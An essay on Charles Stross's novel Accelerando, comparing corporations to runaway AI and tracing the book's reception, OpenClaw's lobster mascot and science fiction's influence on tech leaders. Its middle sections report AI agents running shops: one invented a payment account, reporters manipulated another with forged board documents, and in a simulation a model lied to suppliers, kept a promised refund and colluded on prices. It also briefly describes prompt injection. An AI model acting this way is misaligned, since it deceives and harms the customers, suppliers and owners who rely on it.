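A large company can design an airliner, which no individual could do, by dividing the work into pieces that people can understand. But on any single hard problem, it is rarely much better than its best employee. In 1999 Garry Kasparov, then the world chess champion, played one game over the internet against more than 50,000 people, who argued over each move, took advice from strong young players and voted. Most of them could never have played so well alone, but Kasparov still won. A company also can't copy its best engineer the way it could copy software.

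Companies are mortal too. Stross noted that the average time an American company spends in the S&P 500 had fallen from sixty years in the 1950s to under twenty. Some of the companies that left the index were taken over and survive as parts of others, but the decline doesn't fit how an increasingly powerful species would behave.

Courts can restrain companies, though slowly. Chiang thought that Google, Facebook and Amazon escaped antitrust scrutiny because they didn't raise prices. Digitopoly's *Ted Chiang gets a ton of economics wrong* (2017) replied that the companies attracted plenty of scrutiny and held back because of it. Both had a point. The US government sued Google in 2020, and a judge ruled in 2024 that it had illegally kept a monopoly in search, but in 2025 he declined to make it sell its Chrome browser. The government also sued Facebook in 2020 for buying up rivals and lost in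 2025, partly because TikTok had become a serious competitor during the long case. The Facebook case shows regulatory lag, but also that other companies can restrain a company when the law doesn't.

Chiang also asked why Facebook wouldn't sell a version without advertisements, and took this as proof that showing advertisements was its real goal. The Digitopoly reply was that users wouldn't pay as much as advertisers did. In November 2023 Facebook's owner, Meta, began selling an ad-free version in Europe, after European courts and regulators had restricted its use of personal data. This suggests that advertisements were a way to make money rather than the company's goal, since a paperclip maximizer would not give up paperclips because new rules had changed the cost of making them.

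A MetaFilter reader discussing Stross's talk objected more generally that companies respond to the society around them, while the imaginary machine pursues only its own goal. But companies respond mainly to people who can pay or sue them. Oil and chemical companies began putting lead in petrol in the 1920s. Doctors warned at once that it was poisonous, but the people breathing the fumes had no way to charge for the damage. Feedback from society did eventually end the sale of leaded petrol for cars, but it took about a century, and the last country stopped in 2021.

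The most important difference between companies and AI is that companies depend on people who can refuse orders. In 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a letter against a contract to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon, some resigned, and Google let the contract lapse. Their victory was partly temporary, because in 2025 Google dropped its promise not to build AI for weapons. Many employees obey orders they dislike because they need the wages. But anyone planning a serious crime inside a company risks an accountant, secretary or engineer refusing to help or going to the police.

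The comparison explains very well how a system can harm people whom nobody inside it wishes to harm, and why good intentions at the top don't prevent it. But it understates how dangerous a superintelligence would be. People have survived several centuries of corporations largely because corporations were slow and needed people for everything.

### Replacing the people inside

In a 2022 passage that ayjay quotes beside Stross's, the artist and writer James Bridle says that companies mostly use humans as their "sensors and effectors", the parts that perceive the world and act on it. Companies can now buy those parts as software. *Accelerando* imagined the end of that process, with companies creating and trading one another faster than any tax office can follow. The first real experiments were much more modest.

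In the spring of 2025, Anthropic and the start-up Andon Labs let a version of Claude run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. Claude chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers by text, while people filled the fridge. It ran the business badly. It did not accept an offer of $100 for a pack of soft drinks that cost $15 online. It gave discounts to almost anyone who asked, sold metal cubes for less than it had paid, and for a while told customers to send payments to an account it had made up. The business started with $1,000 and ended with less than $800.

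Newer models with better tools improved the shop's finances by the end of the year. But when the *Wall Street Journal* tried a similar machine in its newsroom, reporters talked it into giving away its goods, and it finished more than $1,000 in debt. Anthropic had added a second AI as chief executive to impose discipline, but the reporters removed it with forged documents from an imaginary board.

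These shops failed in the opposite way from a paperclip maximizer. Their developers had trained the models to be helpful, and they helped customers at the expense of the business. The results are less reassuring than they look, because an owner can give a model different instructions. In February 2026 Andon Labs reported on a simulated vending business in which it had told Claude Opus 4.6 to do whatever it took to maximise its bank balance after a year. The model made more money than any that Andon Labs had tested before. It also promised a customer a refund and then decided to keep the money, lied to suppliers, and fixed prices with competitors run by other models. The model may have realised that the customers were imaginary, so this is only weak evidence about how it would run a real shop.

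A human manager told to do "whatever it takes" usually understands that the owner doesn't mean fraud, and is also afraid of prison. Software doesn't fear prison, and it may not understand what the owner means either. Nils Köbis and colleagues, in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (2025), asked people to instruct a human or a language model to report die rolls for them, with more money for higher numbers. When told outright to cheat, the language models obeyed far more often than the humans did.

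Developers can train models to refuse, and a model that refuses reliably might be a better safeguard than a frightened clerk. But in a company with 10,000 employees, each has their own conscience, and a wrongdoer needs everyone who finds out to go along or stay quiet. If 10,000 copies of one model do the work instead, and one copy accepts a wrongdoer's request, the others probably will too.

In *Ascended Economy?*, Scott Alexander argued that once software runs companies, regulating them becomes the same problem as giving an AI the right goals. He expected a very clever machine to treat a rule against paving over the Amazon as an obstacle to its goals and look for a loophole. He imagined an automated Uber that takes payment in Bitcoin and rewards anyone who lends it computing power. The company would keep running even if a government arrested its programmer.

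He probably exaggerates how hard it would be to stop. The passengers would need an app, the drivers would need insurance, and the cars would be on public roads where the police could find them. A company that dealt only in data would be much harder to catch. The authorities took years to deal with the human-run Uber, even though it had offices, executives, a bank account and staff who responded to the courts.

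## Warning, forecast or instruction manual: how Accelerando has been read

Readers disagree about whether *Accelerando* celebrates the future it describes, warns against it or forecasts it. Each reading has support in the text, partly because the mood changes so much between the first story and the last.

### Celebration and tragedy

Readers who see Accelerando as a celebration draw mainly on its opening stories. Manfred is clever and generous, people keep giving him free drinks, and Stross introduces inventions so quickly that most get only a sentence. A reader can easily finish these stories wanting Manfred's glasses. Some readers wrote to Stross assuming that he, like them, believed in the singularity, which helped provoke his 2011 essay against it.

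In May, eamag (2026) started a Hacker News discussion of the novel titled *Accelerando (2005)*. One commenter had enjoyed the futurism as a young man, but reread the book 15 or 20 years later and decided that "the whole thing is a tragedy". Stross, posting as cstross, agreed and wrote that "by the end of the book our entire species is extinct" and survives only as simulations or memories.

A reader could easily miss this, because the last chapter has a marriage, a seven-year-old boy and a family quarrel. Several of the characters are copies, or people rebuilt from recordings. Stross's description is right if such people no longer count as human, or if the whole chapter is a machine's recollection. Another commenter called the book optimistic because something resembling humanity survives.

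Accelerando can be read as a warning even though humanity does not go extinct, since the Vile Offspring wreck the Earth and drive the survivors into exile. Stross was already reading it this way in a 2013 blog post, before chatbots became unpopular with writers. He pointed out that horrible things happen in the background of what looks like an optimistic book, and that most of humanity dies and comes back in mutilated form.

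One commenter thought the book was techno-optimistic, whatever Stross intended, because whole classes of problems, such as disease, disappear once people are simulations. This is a fair criticism, since the Macxes get second chances that no living family has. The commenter also saw no hint that the simulations were imperfect, but this overlooks the refugees whom the Vile Offspring piece together from historical records, and the rebuilt Pamela, who can't tell what Aineko has changed in her.

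### Manfred's agents and OpenClaw

The first commenter in eamag's thread wrote that the book's prophecies were frightening because they were coming true. The commenter compared the software in Manfred's glasses to OpenClaw, a free AI assistant by the Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger. Users send it a task through an app such as WhatsApp, and it carries out the task using a language model and the user's own computer. Willison (2026) reported in *Moltbook is the most interesting place on the internet right now* that over 114,000 people had starred the two-month-old project on the code-sharing site GitHub.

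The comparison works well for the basic idea, since Manfred sends software off to investigate something and gets a report back, and one commenter had used Google's research agent in much the same way. Commenters also discussed "Tourist", in which a thief takes Manfred's glasses and he can hardly function without them. Others replied that this kind of helplessness was nothing new, because city dwellers already depended on electricity and running water that they couldn't replace.

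OpenClaw is far less dependable than Manfred's software. A sceptic in the thread compared calling it a fulfilled prophecy to calling a hoverboard a flying car. Platformer's *Five ways of thinking about Moltbook* described trying the assistant, called its promise "a mirage", and considered it unsafe for anyone without serious technical expertise. Willison worried about *prompt injection*, in which somebody hides instructions in an email or web page and the agent follows them as if they came from its owner.

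The claims about law and economics are weaker. The first commenter, writing from memory, expected AI courts to settle lawsuits between automated companies in milliseconds. Somebody else pointed to an AI arbitrator that the American Arbitration Association offers, but a human arbitrator still reviews its decisions. Another commenter saw Google's new standard for AI shopping agents as the first step towards Economics 2.0. Those agents spend people's money on things people want, whereas Economics 2.0 has no place for people.

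### Where the lobster came from

OpenClaw's mascot is a space lobster, and several readers assumed it came from the novel. The blogger behind Tao of Mac (2026) connected the two in January. He counts *Accelerando* among his favourite books and had owned the web address lobsters.social.

OpenClaw's own records suggest a different origin for the lobster. Willison (2026) traced the project's names through the saved versions of its introductory page. It began on 24 November 2025 as Warelay, a tool for relaying WhatsApp messages, with no mention of a lobster. The lobster first appeared on 3 December, along with the name CLAWDIS. The project then became Clawdbot, briefly Moltbot, and on 30 January 2026 OpenClaw. Its *Credits* page gives the formula "CLAW + TARDIS", after the time machine in the British television series *Doctor Who*. "Claw" is a pun on Claude, the Anthropic model that Steinberger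 was using.

Steinberger gave the same explanation on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for OpenClaw*). He said the mascot was originally a lobster in a TARDIS because he is a big *Doctor Who* fan and wanted it to be weird. OpenClaw's official history includes a joke about Daleks, the villains of that series, and doesn't mention Stross.

Steinberger also said that he had told the agent to name itself, and he couldn't fully explain the lobster. The novel is free online, so it was probably in the model's training data. The idea of a lobster in space might have come from there, though nobody has any evidence that it did.

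### The first chapter as a forecast

Many of the ideas in "Lobsters" were already in circulation in 1998, when Stross says he wrote it.

| In "Lobsters" | Already visible in 1998 | By late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Glasses that show news and messages | Researchers at MIT wore computers with head-mounted displays all day | Right, though most people still use phones |
| Software that does research for its owner | The Remembrance Agent (1996) searched a user's files for anything relevant to what they were typing | Right, but less reliable than in the story |
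| A neural network that learns English from television | Small neural networks read handwriting on cheques | Right in outline |
| A man who gives away ideas and lives on gifts | Programmers wrote free software partly for reputation | Free software is everywhere, but its authors still pay for their flights |
| The break-up of Microsoft | The US government had just sued the company | Wrong: an appeals court cancelled the break-up in June 2001 |
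| Uploaded lobsters | Laboratories had mapped the nerves of a lobster's stomach | Wrong so far |
| A comet factory that makes most of its own parts | A NASA study had designed a self-copying factory for the Moon in 1980 | Wrong so far |

Stross predicted software much better than he predicted biology, space or the courts. In his boldest successful prediction, the lobsters learn to talk by creating a "billion-node neural network" and feeding it children's programmes. A well-known neural network for reading handwriting in 1998 had about 60,000 adjustable connections, so this was a huge leap in scale. Engineers later produced fluent language by training enormous networks on human writing.

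Stross was wrong about which ability would come first, though. His lobsters understand their predicament perfectly well but speak broken English, while language models wrote fluent English years before they could reason reliably. The lobsters say their grammar is bad because they fear that hidden fingerprints in their lessons would reveal what they had copied, a worry about copyright that is still very relevant.

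In eamag's thread, one commenter also credited Stross with predicting smart contracts, which are agreements that software carries out automatically, and companies that run on them. Manfred's web of companies with rules written in Python does resemble this. But the computer scientist Nick Szabo had described smart contracts by the mid-1990s, and Wei Dai proposed an electronic currency called b-money in 1998. According to Aeon's *Silicon Valley has a science fiction problem* (2026), Dai belonged to both the extropian circle and the cypherpunks, who wanted to protect privacy with cryptography. Stross had been on an extropian mailing list since 1991. He and the engineers drew on the same conversations, which could explain their similar ideas without either side having predicted or copied anything.

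The 1998 date doesn't apply to all of the printed text. Aineko's name plays on Sony's Aibo, which went on sale in 1999, so Stross probably added at least that detail later. A bigger problem is that some of a story's dozens of throwaway ideas are bound to prove right, and readers remember those. Stross has discouraged people from treating writers as forecasters. In 2023 he wrote that writers were trying to earn a living, and that "any foresight is strictly coincidental".

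### The Torment Nexus

That remark comes from *Tech Billionaires Need to Stop Trying to Make the Science Fiction They...*, which Stross wrote for Scientific American after giving a talk in Stuttgart in November 2023. *Science Fiction Is Not a Manual for the Future* (2023) reported on the talk that week. Its title, "We're sorry we created the Torment Nexus", refers to a joke that the writer Alex Blechman posted in 2021. In the joke, a novelist invents the Torment Nexus as a cautionary tale, and a technology company proudly announces that it has built the device from the classic novel *Don't Create the Torment Nexus*.

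*We're sorry we created the Torment Nexus* (Werdmuller, 2023) quotes Stross's "heartfelt apology" for his part in the rise of Silicon Valley's oligarchs. Stross said these men had read cyberpunk novels, which are mostly about hackers in societies run by corporations, and "mistook a dystopia for a road map" (quoted in Willison, 2023). His examples in the article include Elon Musk's plans for Mars, Jeff Bezos's plans for giant orbital habitats, and the $10 billion Mark Zuckerberg had spent on the Metaverse, a virtual world named after the one in Neal Stephenson's novel *Snow Crash* (1992).

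Stross also argues in the article that the magazine editors Hugo Gernsback and John W. Campbell built a taste for frontier conquest and technical fixes into American science fiction, and that Campbell was a racist. Later writers recycled what they had read, much as a language model trained on the output of other models repeats their faults.

The economist Noah Smith replied to Stross in the Noahpinion post *In defense of science fiction*. He accepted that people can take a warning as an invitation. After Michael Lewis described the excesses of bond trading in *Liar's Poker*, fans asked him how to become bond traders. But Smith found hardly any Torment Nexuses on Stross's list. He argued that novelists usually present space settlements as a sign of human success, and longer lives and virtual worlds as good things with drawbacks.

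Smith also noticed that Stross's two complaints are nearly opposites, since a billionaire who builds a dystopia has misunderstood its author, while one who absorbs Campbell's politics has understood Campbell very well. Both complaints could be true of different books, but they need different evidence. Smith suspected that rich men mostly choose fiction that matches their existing views, and admitted that this is hard to test.

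*Snow Crash* is a better example for Stross than Smith acknowledges. Taşkale points out in Aeon that the novel's government has collapsed, corporate franchises run daily life, and the hero delivers pizza for the Mafia. Only the virtual world offers him any dignity. Zuckerberg borrowed the virtual world and said nothing about the rest. Even so, a company can copy a device from a dystopia without copying the society around it. Stephenson himself evidently doesn't think the metaverse should be avoided, since he co-founded a company in 2022 to help build an open one.

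Taşkale collects many similar cases of selective reading, and SFRA Review (2026), a journal of science fiction research, called his overall point solid. He says that fiction doesn't cause these projects but helps make them thinkable. He is less careful when he says that Silicon Valley turned the warning in William Gibson's *Neuromancer* (1984) into a product roadmap. By his own account, the industry built an open internet first and drifted into corporate control later, which doesn't suggest that it was following a plan.

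### The books that tech leaders name

Boucher and McAvan (2026), in *The Digital Tech Broligarchy's Interest in Left-Wing Science Fiction*, found that the writer billionaires name most is Iain M. Banks. His Culture novels describe a society without money or compulsory work, in which benevolent superintelligences run almost everything. Musk, Bezos and Zuckerberg have all praised or recommended them, as have Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Their liking for these novels is evidence against the claim that billionaires are copying dystopias.

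Stross likes the same books. In eamag's thread he said that he wanted "Banksian fully automated luxury gay space communism" and hated what technology had become. Banks was a socialist who detested the super-rich, so Stross objects to what these readers leave out. Boucher and McAvan think the novels are partly at fault too. In Banks's utopia, machines manipulate other societies for those societies' own good, and a reader who expects to own the machines may find that idea convenient. Boucher and McAvan see the novels as a ready-made way for companies to describe and justify what they already want to do, but don't go as far as saying that Silicon Valley is trying to turn fiction into fact.

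The historian Jill Lepore puts more weight on what tech leaders haven't read. In the interview *Silicon Valley reads a lot of science fiction* (2026), she says they want Robert Heinlein and Isaac Asimov, with their rockets and robots, and ignore Octavia Butler, Ursula Le Guin and Ted Chiang. Tech leaders' enthusiasm for Banks suggests that they read a little more widely than this. Lepore's account also fits Smith's suspicion better than Stross's slogan, because people who avoid unwelcome books can't mistake them for plans.

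### What fiction has demonstrably changed

Good evidence of influence would be a dated record in which somebody who built or decided something names the fiction that prompted it, and a few such records exist. In 1988 John Walker, a founder of the software company Autodesk, wrote an internal paper proposing a "cyberpunk initiative" to build a doorway into cyberspace within twelve months, using a word from Gibson's fiction. Autodesk showed a prototype the next year. Musk told investors that Tesla's Cybertruck would look like something from the film *Blade Runner*. In both cases the fiction clearly affected the design, but other people were already building virtual reality headsets, and Tesla would presumably have made some kind of truck anyway.

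Names are weaker evidence of science fiction's influence. Musk lands rockets on barges named after Banks's spaceships, but he could have called them anything. Resemblance is even weaker evidence, because it can be unintended. *Does Silicon Valley Dream of Philip K. Dick?* (Wang and Farrell, 2026) argues that the real future increasingly looks like Dick's novels, with their deranged billionaires and machines that claim to be conscious. Silicon Valley apparently didn't plan this, since it prefers to talk about Asimov and Arthur C. Clarke.

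Fiction has also changed how people think about dangerous computers. The best-documented case is the film *WarGames*, in which a teenager breaks into a military computer and nearly starts a nuclear war. President Reagan watched it in June 1983 and asked his top general whether that could really happen. The general reported that the problem was much worse than the president thought, and in 1984 Reagan signed a directive on computer security.

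For AI risk, the clearest example is *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a long fan fiction that the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky began in 2010. In LessWrong's reader surveys in the early 2010s, hundreds of people said it had brought them to the site, where AI risk was a central subject. The surveys are evidence that a story can recruit people to a cause, but they don't show that this one changed readers' minds about the risk.

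Nothing comparable has been found for *Accelerando*. The economists and philosophers who later argued that machines could out-compete humans reached that view in other ways, and OpenClaw owes more to *Doctor Who*. The novel's documented influence is on individual readers. One wrote in eamag's thread that he had found it by chance at 17 and that it had helped lead him into software and hacking.
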